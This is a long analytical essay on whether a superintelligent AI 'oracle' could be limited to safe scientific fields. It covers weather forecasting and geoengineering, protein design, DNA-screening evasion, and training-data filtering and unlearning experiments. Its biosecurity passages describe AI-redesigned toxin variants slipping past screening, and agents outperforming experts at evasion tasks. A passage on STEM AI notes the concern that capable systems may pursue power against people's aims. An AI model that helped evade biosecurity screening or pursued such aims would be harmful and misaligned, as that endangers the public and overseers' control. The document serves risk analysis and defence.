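The most direct way to misuse atmospheric science is to predict how a poison would drift over a city, but emergency services need the same kind of forecast. In March 2011 Japanese officials had computer forecasts of where radioactive material from the Fukushima nuclear plant would blow, but did not give them to local people in time. Residents of the town of Namie sheltered for several days in a district under the plume. An oracle that refused all such questions could also leave people in danger without the forecasts they need.

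Better models would add little to the danger of a chemical or biological attack. Governments already publish detailed wind forecasts and software that tracks pollution. An attacker must first obtain or make the substance, which is much harder and depends on chemistry or biology.

From 1967 to 1972 the American military seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam, hoping that extra rain would wash out the Ho Chi Minh trail, a supply route. Nobody established how much rain this added. After the operation became public, governments negotiated the Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD), which opened for signature in 1977. It bans the hostile use of techniques that alter the environment if the effects on another member state are widespread, long-lasting or severe. A note agreed during the talks defines "widespread" as an area of several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" as months or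 about a season. Fewer than half of the world's states have joined.

Cloud seeding depends much more on aircraft and suitable clouds than on forecasts, but an oracle might make a subtler method possible. If small disturbances can grow into large ones, someone with a good enough model could look for a small push that would divert a storm. In the early 2000s, the meteorologist Ross Hoffman used a simulation to calculate changes to the surrounding air that would have steered Hurricane Iniki away from the Hawaiian island of Kauai. Someone could use the same calculation to steer a storm towards an island. Vonich and Hakim's procedure is mathematically similar because it also searches for the starting state that leads to a chosen outcome.

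Making the push would be the hard part. Warming all the air on Earth by half a degree would take about 2.6 × 10^21 joules, around four years of the world's energy use. A well-aimed push could be far smaller, but then the errors that forecasters can't measure would be as large as the push and grow just as fast, so the attacker would not know where the storm would go. This limit on forecasting makes the weapon a remote danger even with a superintelligent adviser.

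Solar geoengineering is a more realistic concern. A state could cool the planet by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 had the same effect, lowering global temperatures by about half a degree for a year or so. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a modest programme would cost a little over $2 billion a year, mostly for a new type of high-flying aircraft, which dozens of governments could afford. Cooling one hemisphere more than the other can shift tropical rain, and several of the worst droughts in Africa's Sahel region followed volcanic eruptions in the Northern Hemisphere. A state acting alone to reduce its own heat might therefore ruin harvests in another country.

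Better models would matter here, though they could increase or reduce the danger. A government might hesitate to start spraying while the side effects are unclear, and an oracle that worked them out would remove that hesitation. It could also find a pattern of spraying that did much less harm, or show convincingly that none exists. ENMOD probably would not cover a state that meant only to cool itself, because the treaty bans hostile uses and expressly exempts peaceful ones. But if the oracle had publicly predicted that the spraying would make a neighbour's monsoon fail, a state that went ahead could hardly call the result an accident. On balance, publishing the answers seems safer than giving them to one government. The decision to spray would still depend on aircraft and political will, which the oracle does not supply.

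### A climate oracle without its neighbours

Weather and climate modelling has a low dual-use density, defined at the start as harm enabled relative to good done. Its density is clearly lower than that of number theory, where a single answer could expose the world's messages at once. All the harms above require more than a better model, and better models could also help prevent the worst of them, a badly planned attempt to cool the planet. The estimate is least certain for geoengineering, because it depends on how governments would react to knowledge that nobody has had yet.

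Weather and climate modelling would be easier to define as a permitted field than mathematics without cryptography, but the restriction would still exclude useful work. Aerosols, or airborne particles, are among the largest sources of uncertainty in climate science, so an operator who excluded their chemistry and physics to hinder poisoners would also make climate models worse.

Warnings would keep most of their value even if the oracle were barred from every neighbouring science, because people can act on news of a heatwave or a cyclone without further help from it. Seasonal forecasts would lose somewhat more, since a farmer who knows that the rains will be late also wants to know what to plant, which is a question for agronomists. Extending weather forecasts would also depend partly on other fields. The extra three to five days that Zhang and colleagues found require much better measurements,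 and while a climate oracle could say where new instruments would help most, engineers would have to design them. The oracle could deliver almost none of the benefits of cutting emissions. What remains could save thousands of lives a year, which is ample reason to build such an oracle, but it is far from a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

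## Protein structure prediction and protein design

Structural biology has a better claim than climate modelling to be transformative, because almost everything a living cell does depends on proteins and most drugs work by attaching to one. Its answers can also be much closer to something a person could make and misuse. How close depends largely on whether people ask an oracle for a protein's shape, what it will attach to, or a new protein to do a particular job.

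### From describing a protein to inventing one

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and nearly all living things use the same 20 kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Structure prediction works out this shape from the protein's sequence, which is the order of its amino acids. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did this about as accurately as laboratory experiments, which surprised most biologists.

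Predicting what a protein binds means working out where another molecule will fit and how tightly it will hold. AlphaFold 3 shows how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and possible drugs. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) explains that a newer system from Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, also estimates the tightness. In the simplest case, the share of target proteins that a drug occupies is

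C / (C + K),

where C is the drug's concentration and K is the concentration at which half the targets are occupied. Tighter binding means a smaller K, so a lower dose is enough.

Protein design reverses structure prediction, starting with a function and looking for a sequence that would perform it. A chain of only 100 amino acids has 20^100 possible sequences, more than 10^130, so nobody could test them all. AI models trained on natural proteins can propose good candidates directly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that one model, ESM3, produced a working fluorescent protein whose sequence was only 58 per cent identical to the nearest known one. Another, AlphaProteo, designed proteins that bind their targets 3 to 300 times more tightly than earlier designs. At a dose where an earlier design occupied half its targets, one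 that binds 300 times more tightly would occupy 99.7 per cent.

Hazard generally rises from structure prediction to binding prediction to design. Someone who already has a toxin gains little from seeing its shape. A binding prediction is more useful to them, because the calculation that finds a medicine to block a receptor could also find a poison that blocks it. Design can produce a harmful protein that no list of dangerous proteins includes. Chan and colleagues extend the sequence to whole genomes, then living organisms, and finally dangerous organisms, treating each as a separate achievement. AI-designed genomes have yielded 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. No published study has reported a successful laboratory test of an AI-designed human pathogen.

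Telling an oracle to predict protein structures but refuse to design proteins would not be enough to keep it to low-hazard uses, because anyone who can ask for enough predictions can use them to do some design. In 2021, researchers at the University of Washington started with random sequences, changed them a little at a time, and kept the changes that, according to a structure predictor, made them more likely to fold well. Some of the resulting proteins folded as intended in the laboratory.

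### What AlphaFold has done for research

Determining one protein structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). Biologists have published about 130,000 distinct structures since the 1970s. The free AlphaFold database holds more than 200 million predicted ones. Determining these by experiment at $100,000 each would have cost $20 trillion, but nobody would have paid for most of them, so that figure is a poor measure of their value.

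Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, linked 550,000 publications and almost two million researchers to AlphaFold 2. Most of these links are indirect, since a paper counts if it cites another paper that cites AlphaFold. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that a little over 35,000 papers cite AlphaFold itself.

The same study found that researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49 per cent higher than other structural biologists did. Papers linked to AlphaFold were also twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles. Google DeepMind calls the analysis independent, though the Innovation Growth Lab, which published it, acknowledges the company's support.

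Hill and Stein looked at every experimental structure in the main public archive and found that the overall rate of new structures had hardly changed since 2021. Both findings can be true, because productive laboratories may have adopted AlphaFold sooner. Hill and Stein cite research showing that highly productive structural biologists did. The overall rate is the better measure of what science gained, and by that measure AlphaFold has neither replaced experiments nor noticeably increased their number. It has made some experiments easier, because researchers can use a predicted shape as a starting point when interpreting their measurements.

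The gain is clearer in research that uses structures. Hill and Stein compared proteins whose structure was unknown before AlphaFold with proteins that already had a known structure, for which a prediction added little. Papers about the first group then rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to papers about the second. Some of this increase may come from biologists switching from one protein to another, so total research may have grown by less. But the result suggests that the lack of a structure had been holding back work on thousands of neglected proteins.

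### What has reached patients

The same comparison found no increase in early drug research on the newly predicted proteins during the first three years. The data are noisy and leave out companies' private experiments. Even so, this is a poor result for a technology that many people expected to transform medicine quickly.

Isomorphic Labs was founded in 2021 to turn this work into drugs, but it had not given one to a human by mid-2026, according to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had expected trials by the end of 2025 and later moved the date to the end of 2026, CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* reports. The company still described its results as preclinical when it announced $5 billion of new funding on 17 November (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

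Other companies are further ahead. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is due to decide in early 2027 on zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug. Its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, so people disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* lists no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval.

Older methods in structural biology had already helped patients. According to Hill and Stein, experiments that quickly determined the structure of the coronavirus spike protein helped the designers of the mRNA vaccines. In 2022 South Korea approved a Covid-19 vaccine built on a protein particle designed by computer several years before AlphaFold 2. Both cases are good evidence that knowing and designing protein shapes can save lives, but the vaccines also depended on factories and clinical trials.

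Clinical trials are the slowest part of drug development, and a protein oracle could do little to shorten them. According to the FDA figures quoted in the tracker, about 70 per cent of drugs pass the first phase, 33 per cent of those pass the second, and 25 to 30 per cent of the remainder pass the third, so only six or seven in a hundred pass all three. Better-designed molecules might improve the odds, but many drugs bind their target well and fail because blocking that target doesn't treat the disease. Predicting those failures requires disease biology, which an operator might well exclude.

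### How well DNA companies catch redesigned proteins

To make a designed protein, a laboratory usually orders DNA that encodes it and puts the DNA into cells, which produce the protein. Companies that sell DNA compare orders with the sequences of known dangerous proteins. But AI can rewrite a protein so that its sequence looks different while its predicted shape stays much the same.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used open-source AI to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins, as heise online reported, and ran them through four commercial screening systems. Thousands got through, according to Microsoft's summary of the study. The team then worked with the screening providers to update the software, which caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences in a second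 trial, according to GlobalSpec.

The two results can't be compared directly, because the first covers misses among all the variants and the second covers only the most dangerous. They still show that the weakness was real and that defenders could repair most of it once they knew about it. The experiment was done only on computers, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have worked as proteins, and the missed 3 per cent may include many harmless ones.

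A protein that resembles nothing known is harder to screen for. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called predicting such future proteins of concern a significant challenge. A superintelligent oracle might design one without anyone, including the person who asked, recognising the danger. AI agents are already good at evading screening. Chan and colleagues report a benchmark in which every agent tested did better than the median human expert on tasks that included such evasion.

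Some laboratories can also make DNA on their own machines instead of ordering it. In ChEnected's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), study co-author James Diggans points to a 2023 US executive order that encourages equipment makers to check their customers. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in January 2025 the government revoked the main 2023 order on AI, which called for screening standards. An oracle's owner should therefore not assume that somebody else will stop a dangerous design later.

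### What the Global Risk Index can and can't separate

An operator who wants to permit only some branches of structural biology needs to know which are safe. The closest thing to a survey is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, published in 2025 by the research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index*, puts the total at 1,131 tools, while Chan and colleagues put it at 1,107. The index team shortlisted 367 that might be at the frontier and assessed 57 in detail.

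The index sorts tools into eight categories:

- protein engineering
- small biomolecule design
- viral vector design (harmless viruses that carry genes into cells)
- genetic modification and genome design
- pathogen property prediction
- host–pathogen interaction prediction
- immune system modelling and vaccine design
- experimental design, simulation and automation

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools Red, for high concern, and 15 Amber, which calls for a closer look at each case. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

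The index does not name the tools it assessed, so an operator can't tell whether those 29 tools all belong to a few harmless branches of science, or turn the safer half into a list of permitted subjects. The omission is probably deliberate, since a public list of the most dangerous tools would be an attention hazard.

RAND's published material suggests that the ratings depend more on what a tool does than on the branch it belongs to. Several tools rated Red perform functions such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen escape the immune system. This is a form of prediction, as is the seemingly safe task of predicting only the shape of an existing protein. Vaccine makers want the same predictions about mutations to keep up with a changing virus, so excluding that function would also hinder defence against the virus.

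Manlangit and colleagues say that protein engineering has more items needing immediate action than any other category. This is weak evidence because it comes from a short hackathon paper, and the category is very broad. It includes tools for improving laundry enzymes as well as tools that could improve a toxin. Predicting the shapes of ordinary proteins is probably the safest part of the field, but that can't be confirmed from the anonymous ratings.

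A rating also reflects a tool's maturity and availability. Eight of the 13 Red tools were fully open source, and a private tool with the same abilities might have rated lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites another survey in which only 3 per cent of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Refusing a dangerous task prevents little harm if a free tool can already do it, so an oracle's refusals matter most for tasks that only the oracle can do.

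Zakaria warns that the risk changes fundamentally when someone connects a biological tool to a general-purpose AI that can plan and repeat experiments. A superintelligent oracle would combine the abilities of all eight categories of tool in one system, so ratings of separate tools are likely to understate its hazard, even for tasks that look harmless in isolation.

### Enzymes that break down plastic

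Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and some can digest plastic. In 2016 Japanese scientists described a bacterium, found near a bottle-recycling plant, that digests PET, the plastic in most drinks bottles. Its enzyme was slow and lost its shape when warmed. In 2022 a team at the University of Texas at Austin used machine learning to choose some of the mutations for an improved version. The new enzyme almost completely broke down 51 kinds of used plastic packaging within a week.

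Judged by the enzyme alone, this branch looks ideal to permit, because the enzyme can't reproduce, nobody would choose it as a weapon, and it could make plastic much easier to recycle. But the machine-learning program was trained on thousands of protein structures of all kinds. For each position in the chain, it predicted which amino acid would best suit the surroundings, and it would do the same for a protein unrelated to plastic.

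Most of the other methods are just as general.

| Step in improving the enzyme | What changes for an unrelated protein |
|---|---|
| Predict its shape | Only the sequence |
| Make it more stable | Only the sequence, and the conditions it must survive |
| Work out how plastic fits into it | The molecule that has to fit |
| Build a new protein around its active part | The active part |
| Measure how fast it digests plastic | The whole test |

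The first two methods carry over unchanged, and only the last step is specific to plastic. In their review, Chan and colleagues describe a model trained on stability measurements that produced more stable versions of a flu virus protein. Vaccine makers want such versions, but an operator who excluded all work on pathogens would exclude them. They also report that RFdiffusion, a design tool, can build proteins around the active part of an enzyme or to bind a chosen target.

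Whether the branch is safe to permit therefore depends on what the oracle provides. If it explains a better general method for making proteins stable, people can use that method on any protein. Much less carries over from the sequence of a finished plastic-digesting enzyme, although a skilled biologist could still learn something from how the enzyme was built. Providing only the sequence keeps nearly all the benefit for recycling, but it would disappoint protein scientists, who wouldn't get the method that produced it.

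The operator would also have to check that each request was about plastic, since a user might describe only the geometry of the part they wanted and not its purpose. The operator could require users to name the plastic and then have the oracle design the enzyme from scratch, which would make it much harder to disguise another purpose. This works for plastic because the goal is specific. A request for a protein that blocks a particular receptor is normal in medicine, but the protein could be a drug or a poison depending on the receptor, the dose and the recipient.

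### From a design to a working protein

A protein design can't harm anyone until someone makes the protein, which takes skill, equipment and materials. The best evidence that these requirements are still an obstacle comes from a randomised trial with 153 participants, summarised by Chan and colleagues. Access to mid-2025 AI models did not significantly improve beginners' ability to complete laboratory tasks resembling some of those used in work with viruses, although beginners with access made slightly more progress. In a 2026 study of tasks done entirely at a computer, beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. AI seems to have helped beginners much more with working out what to do than with carrying out laboratory work.

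A later analysis argues that experts exaggerate how much laboratory work depends on unwritten know-how, and shows that current models can give accurate guidance through a demanding procedure. This doesn't prove that a beginner could follow the guidance, so the trial remains the better evidence about beginners, although it tested models that are now more than a year old. Automation may further reduce the need for know-how. In one experiment, a laboratory robot assembled DNA correctly using instructions written by an OpenAI model.

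Restricting the oracle's fields could help preserve the barrier. An oracle that supplied protein designs but refused questions about laboratory work would not teach a beginner how to make anything. The beginner could ask an ordinary chatbot instead, but that kind of help made little difference in the trial, though newer models may help more.

The need for laboratory work also delays the benefits, perhaps more than the harms. A drug maker must spend several years showing that a new protein is safe and effective, while an attacker doesn't need anyone's approval. The laboratory barrier is weakest against people who already have a laboratory. Chan and colleagues point out that organised groups can pool their skills and that insiders can get around checks. They expect AI to help state programmes proportionally less, because those programmes are already very capable, but even a modest improvement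 could matter more for specialists with advanced equipment. Such specialists might lack only the design, which a superintelligent oracle could supply.

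## Models trained with a hazardous field left out

A developer who does not want an oracle to supply dangerous designs could train it without the science behind them. Researchers have tried this with small models and removed much of the targeted knowledge, while measured performance in other subjects fell modestly. It is harder to tell whether a superintelligent system could work out the missing science for itself.

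### STEM AI and Drexler's specialists

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes STEM AI, a system that would be trained only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would also use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to check that it was not reasoning about anything else. The aim is to keep the system from learning how people think and behave, so that it would be much worse at tricking them.

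Hubinger questions the system's safety because he thinks the best possible problem-solver would probably have aims that conflict with people's. This is a common worry, since more power and resources make almost any problem easier to solve. Restricting the system's thinking to the permitted subjects might stop such aims from forming. But it could still create a second system that thought about other subjects, so developers would need further checks. They might verify that the system pursues no aims at all, or that its only aim is to complete its current task.

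Hubinger left open whether a developer could train such a system without falling behind its rivals, because in 2020 nobody knew how hard science would be for machine learning compared with language. The evidence since then is mixed. AlphaFold shows that a specialised system can do very well, but OpenAI's theorems and Anthropic's attack on HAWK came from general-purpose models. Either ordinary text helps a model with mathematics, or companies find it cheaper to build one model for everything. In either case, a developer who gave up ordinary text would be at a disadvantage.

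Hubinger is more hopeful about what the system could achieve. He grants that confining it to science could greatly limit its uses, but argues that its work on problems such as protein folding and nanotechnology could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI. He gives no estimate of those gains, and AlphaFold has been slow to benefit patients, which is a reason for caution. His most serious objection is that STEM AI, unlike every other proposal on his list, could not help make other AI systems safe, because that work requires thinking about people. STEM AI might therefore speed up the technology for building powerful AI without making it safer.

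*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) had earlier proposed a way to build narrower systems. Drexler assumes that AI systems can already improve one another and that nobody can read what they contain. A developer would use one of them to rewrite a capable learner to be as small as possible while still passing broad tests of learning. Facts that the tests do not require take up space, so the rewriting would drop them. Drexler compares the result to an infant, who can learn any language but starts with no vocabulary. The developer would then make copies, teach each one a single subject and record everything it learned. Resetting a copy after each task would stop it from picking up other knowledge from its questions.

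A narrow specialist can solve only part of most problems, so Drexler would connect several. In his engineering example, one talks to the user, another turns the request into a technical specification, and others propose designs and test them in simulation. He warns that people could also combine safe specialists into a risky system, and that his methods cannot guarantee safety by themselves.

### A border around people and a border around harm

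Both proposals mainly address the danger of an AI with aims of its own. Neither is meant to stop a user from misusing a true answer, and a developer who wanted to prevent that would exclude different subjects. Hubinger's restriction keeps chemistry and engineering, including the nanotechnology he hopes for, because a system can study them without learning about people. A list based on hazard would remove large parts of both fields. One of Drexler's examples of a useful specialist is a system that designs hypersonic aircraft, which involves many of the same problems as designing missiles.

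| Subject | To stop the system modelling people | To keep out dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|
| Topology | Keep | Keep |
| Synthetic chemistry | Keep | Cut in part |
| Virology | Keep | Cut |
| Medieval history | Cut | Keep |
| Child psychology | Cut | Keep |
| Propaganda methods | Cut | Cut |

A developer who wanted both kinds of protection could keep only the subjects that pass both tests, such as topology and the physics of the atmosphere. Even in those subjects, people appear throughout ordinary scientific writing, in case histories, acknowledgements and arguments between rivals. The training text for STEM AI would have to exclude all of that, leaving much less to learn from.

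Every experiment so far has restricted either harmful material or a harmless stand-in for it. The models trained on text could still learn freely about people, so these experiments provide no evidence that STEM AI would work.

### Unlearning hazardous biology

In 2024 a group led by Nathaniel Li released WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The questions are meant to be harmless themselves but to indicate whether a model has more dangerous knowledge. The group also used them to test unlearning, which alters a model after training to suppress what it has learned. Their method changed the model so that hazardous text produced meaningless activity inside it, while its activity on ordinary text stayed nearly the same.

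On a model with seven billion parameters, the biology score fell from about 64 per cent to 31, close to the 25 expected from random guessing. The score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 58 to 57. College biology and computer science held up fairly well, but scores fell much more in introductory virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the hazardous fields. A student or a hospital technician might need both.

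O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Deep Ignorance*, that a person who knows no biology can score 46 per cent on the biology questions by always choosing the longest answer, which is more than the altered model scored. This suggests that unlearning had disrupted the way the model handled such questions, and the low score does not show that the knowledge was gone.

### Removing whole documents

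O'Brien and colleagues removed hazardous material from the training text before training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). To find this material, they used another AI model to pick out 6,178 technical terms from papers related to biological threats. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which came to 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main training text and 9.4 per cent of those in a smaller, more scientific collection used at the end of training. The weak filter treated the main text in the same way but removed only 5 per cent of the final collection, because it removed a document there only if a second program also classified it as hazardous.

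| Score (per cent) | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Hazardous biology, each answer rated separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge, 57 subjects | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

Random guessing scores 25 per cent on both hazard tests. When the models rated each answer without seeing the others, filtering removed essentially all of the hazardous knowledge that the test could detect. When they saw all four answers together, the filtered models kept half or more of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. O'Brien and colleagues had already dropped 405 of the 1,273 biology questions because three other AI models could answer them without reading the question, but they suspect that some shortcuts still worked on the rest. The filtered models may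 instead have used permitted biology to rule out some wrong answers, which would be a mild form of working out what the filter had removed. The scores don't show which explanation is correct.

The loss in performance outside biology was too small to measure reliably. With the weak filter, the score rose by seven points on one general test, which asks for the last word of a passage. Removing virology is unlikely to have caused this, so scores probably vary by several points between training runs for unrelated reasons. A loss of one or two points on another test is therefore weak evidence that filtering did harm.

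The neighbouring sciences probably lost more than these scores show. The list of banned terms includes "inactivated vaccine", "immunosuppressive therapies" and "microcephaly", a condition in which a baby's head is unusually small. On a test collection of labelled documents, the list caught 98 per cent of the hazardous ones, but 42 per cent of the documents it flagged were harmless. With web pages added to the collection, the harmless share rose to 56 per cent. It was probably higher in the real training text, where hazardous documents are rarer. For another model, the team used the second program with a more lenient cut-off and removed only 0.94 per cent of the main text. By that standard, about eight in nine of the documents the list removed were harmless.

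O'Brien and colleagues tested high-school and college biology separately and report only minor effects on general abilities. But they left virology and medical genetics out of that test because those subjects overlap with the hazardous questions, so their figures do not cover the subjects a vaccine researcher would most want to keep.

Building and running the filters took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. Filtering also leaves a model's reasoning intact, so the filtered models could answer hazardous questions well when the prompt included a summary of a relevant paper. An oracle trained this way could still help a user who already had the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues see a possible benefit in this, because a company could connect the model to a database of sensitive biology for trusted users only. Further training can also restore some of what filtering or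 unlearning removes.

### Removing single words

Removing whole documents discards a lot of harmless text. An article about growing vegetables in water, for example, might mention food poisoning only once. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. Their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show any dangerous ability, so they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology.

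The researchers trained a program to label each token as medical or not using the words on both sides of it, because a word like "virus" may refer to an infection or to a computer program. In one version of the experiment, they replaced the medical tokens with a blank marker. In another, they left the tokens in place for the model to read but did not train it to predict them.

After the replacement, the largest model predicted medical text no better than an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to cutting the computing to about a thirtieth. These ratios sound more dramatic than they are, because a model's errors fall slowly as computing increases. Rathi and Radford describe the relationship as

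L ∝ C^(−α),

where L measures how badly the model predicts text and C is the computing spent on training. If α were 0.05 (an invented figure), cutting C by a factor of 7,000 would multiply L by 7,000^0.05, or about 1.56. The model's predictions would be 56 per cent worse, not thousands of times worse.

The filtered models could do very little medicine. They scored close to random guessing on questions from Indian and American medical exams. Their answers to common health questions were rated ten to twenty times lower for correctness than the unfiltered model's, and one answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". The filtered models were slightly worse at biology, but no worse at other sciences or the humanities. When both methods reduced medical ability equally, removing tokens harmed performance in biology less than removing documents did.

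This is the best evidence so far that a developer can remove one subject and keep a closely related one. The method depends on labelling tokens accurately. The labelling program disagreed with the reference labels about 11 per cent of the time, and Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing every token that looks doubtful, but doing so made the models worse at everything.

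Filtering also affects how well a model can screen the questions it receives. The filtered models could still tell medical text from other text, and the token-filtered models learned to refuse health questions about as well as the unfiltered model or better. But the filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would find it hard to train it to answer questions about neurology while refusing those about infectious disease.

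### A genome model without some viruses

The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA instead of written language, applied data filtering to a field that is actually hazardous. The Arc Institute and its partners released the model in 2025. *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences* (2025) puts its training data at 8.8 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. According to *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), the developers deliberately left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi.

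The developers reported that Evo 2 was much worse at predicting the DNA of the excluded viruses than at predicting other DNA, and that its estimates of how mutations affect those viruses' proteins were close to guesswork. Evo 2 kept some related abilities, such as telling harmful from harmless mutations in BRCA1, a human gene linked to breast cancer. The training data still included viruses that infect bacteria, and researchers used models from the Evo family to design the 16 working bacterial viruses described in the previous section.

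Nobody appears to have published an otherwise identical model trained with the missing virus data, so the full loss to neighbouring fields is unknown. Vaccine researchers probably lost the most. Plant scientists who study crop diseases would have wanted the same data, as would doctors who use harmless viruses to carry genes into patients' cells.

Rules that exclude whole viral genomes also cannot remove all viral DNA from the training data. About 8 per cent of the human genome, or roughly 250 million letters, consists of the remains of ancient viruses that inserted themselves into our ancestors' DNA. Evo 2 was trained on these remains as part of the human genome. Most are old and damaged, and Evo 2's poor results on modern viruses suggest that it learned little from them. A more capable system might learn more from the same fragments.

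### What a strong reasoner could work out

Drexler's account suggests that an omission would last if the missing knowledge depends on accidents of history, because reasoning alone cannot recover it. A system that had never seen any Chinese could not deduce a Chinese dictionary. He says the same of most of biology, which depends on how evolution happened to turn out. Even a minimal learner would necessarily keep mathematics, logic and other formal subjects, at least implicitly.

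Leaving codebreaking out of an oracle's training would achieve little if the oracle still learned mathematics. It could start from the axioms, define factoring for itself and look for a fast method. Nothing in principle would stop it, though the omission would slow it down and perhaps deprive it of some good ideas.

Chemistry is a harder case. Drexler counts it as knowledge that depends on facts about the world, such as the mass of the electron, but a system that knew a few such constants and the laws of quantum mechanics could in principle calculate how molecules behave. The physicist Paul Dirac wrote in 1929 that the laws behind all of chemistry were already known and that the difficulty was solving the equations. Removing chemistry textbooks while keeping physics might therefore hold back a present-day model much more than a superintelligent one. But physics alone does not determine whether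 a compound is poisonous, because that also depends on the body it enters.

A model trained without genome data could not guess a particular virus's genome. A coronavirus genome has about 30,000 letters, each one of four, so there are about 10^18,000 possible sequences of that length. But the model does not have to recover a natural sequence if it can design a different one that does the same job, and it may not need the missing facts if it can tell a user which experiments would reveal them. The user would then need a laboratory, so the omission would still slow them down.

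For everyday knowledge, Drexler thinks, as Armstrong does, that people may be unable to judge how much a system could infer.

### Tests of inference

In 2024 Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues tested this worry in *Connecting the Dots*. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on distances between known cities and one labelled only with a code number. None of the training text identified that city. Afterwards the models could identify it as Paris and answer other questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. In another test, models trained on the results of single coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased. The models often failed when the hidden pattern was complicated, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

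These results show that deleting every explicit statement of a fact from the training data may not keep a model from learning it. But the models had already learned about Paris and its location, so they only had to match the clues to something they had learned before. An oracle trained without virology would have to work out facts that had not appeared in its training in any form.

Follow-up studies support a cautious reading. In 2025 Atticus Wang and colleagues found that, in many results of this kind, the extra training had simply pushed the model towards one general concept whatever the question was, which is much less impressive than deduction. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans taught models pairs of invented facts in separate documents, such as who a person's spouse was and where that spouse was born. The models did no better than chance when they had to combine the two facts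 without writing out any reasoning, but they usually succeeded when they could reason step by step.

That last finding matters for an oracle because leading models now reason at length before they answer. A model that can't combine two facts immediately may still do so after a few lines of working. Jan Betley and colleagues also showed in 2025 that each clue can reveal very little. They trained a model on 90 harmless details that matched Adolf Hitler's life, such as a fondness for Wagner, without naming him. The model began to answer as if it were Hitler, though here too it already had information about him.

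A stricter test is to train a system only on text from before a certain year and see whether it reaches later discoveries. Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues did a simple version in 2019 with summaries of materials science papers. Their program represented each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. They used it to rank materials by how likely they were to be good at turning heat into electricity. Within five years, scientists were about eight times as likely to have studied one of its top fifty choices for that purpose as a randomly chosen material. So the older papers contained useful hints that no one had followed up. But the program only suggested candidates, which people still had to make and measure.

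Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, which is to end the training text in 1911 and see whether the system arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Nobody appears to have reported a model that passes, though suitable models exist. Researchers in Zurich and Cologne announced one family, Ranke-4B, in late 2025, with versions whose training text ends in 1913, 1929 and several later years. They built it to study how people in the past saw the world, not to test whether it could make discoveries. Each version has four billion parameters and was trained on about 80 billion tokens, a seventh of what O'Brien and colleagues used. If a model this small failed to find relativity, that would be almost no evidence about what a superintelligent one could do.

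A success would also need careful checking, because later knowledge can get into the training text. A scan of a 1905 book may include a preface from 1960. Rathi and Radford describe a similar leak in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. OpenAI had removed non-English pages from the training text, but about 10 megabytes of French remained in 40 gigabytes (one part in 4,000), mostly as phrases inside English pages. That was enough for GPT-2 to learn some basic French.

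### From small models to a superintelligent one

Every model in these filtering experiments is far from superintelligent. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs only until the unfiltered version could answer half of the original hazardous biology questions, and they say it could not compete with other models of its size. A system that weak has little ability to derive a missing science, so its failure is weak evidence about whether a stronger one could. O'Brien and colleagues also noted in 2025 that several leading companies said they filtered hazardous material from training data, but that none had published precise details of what it removed or how well the filtering worked.

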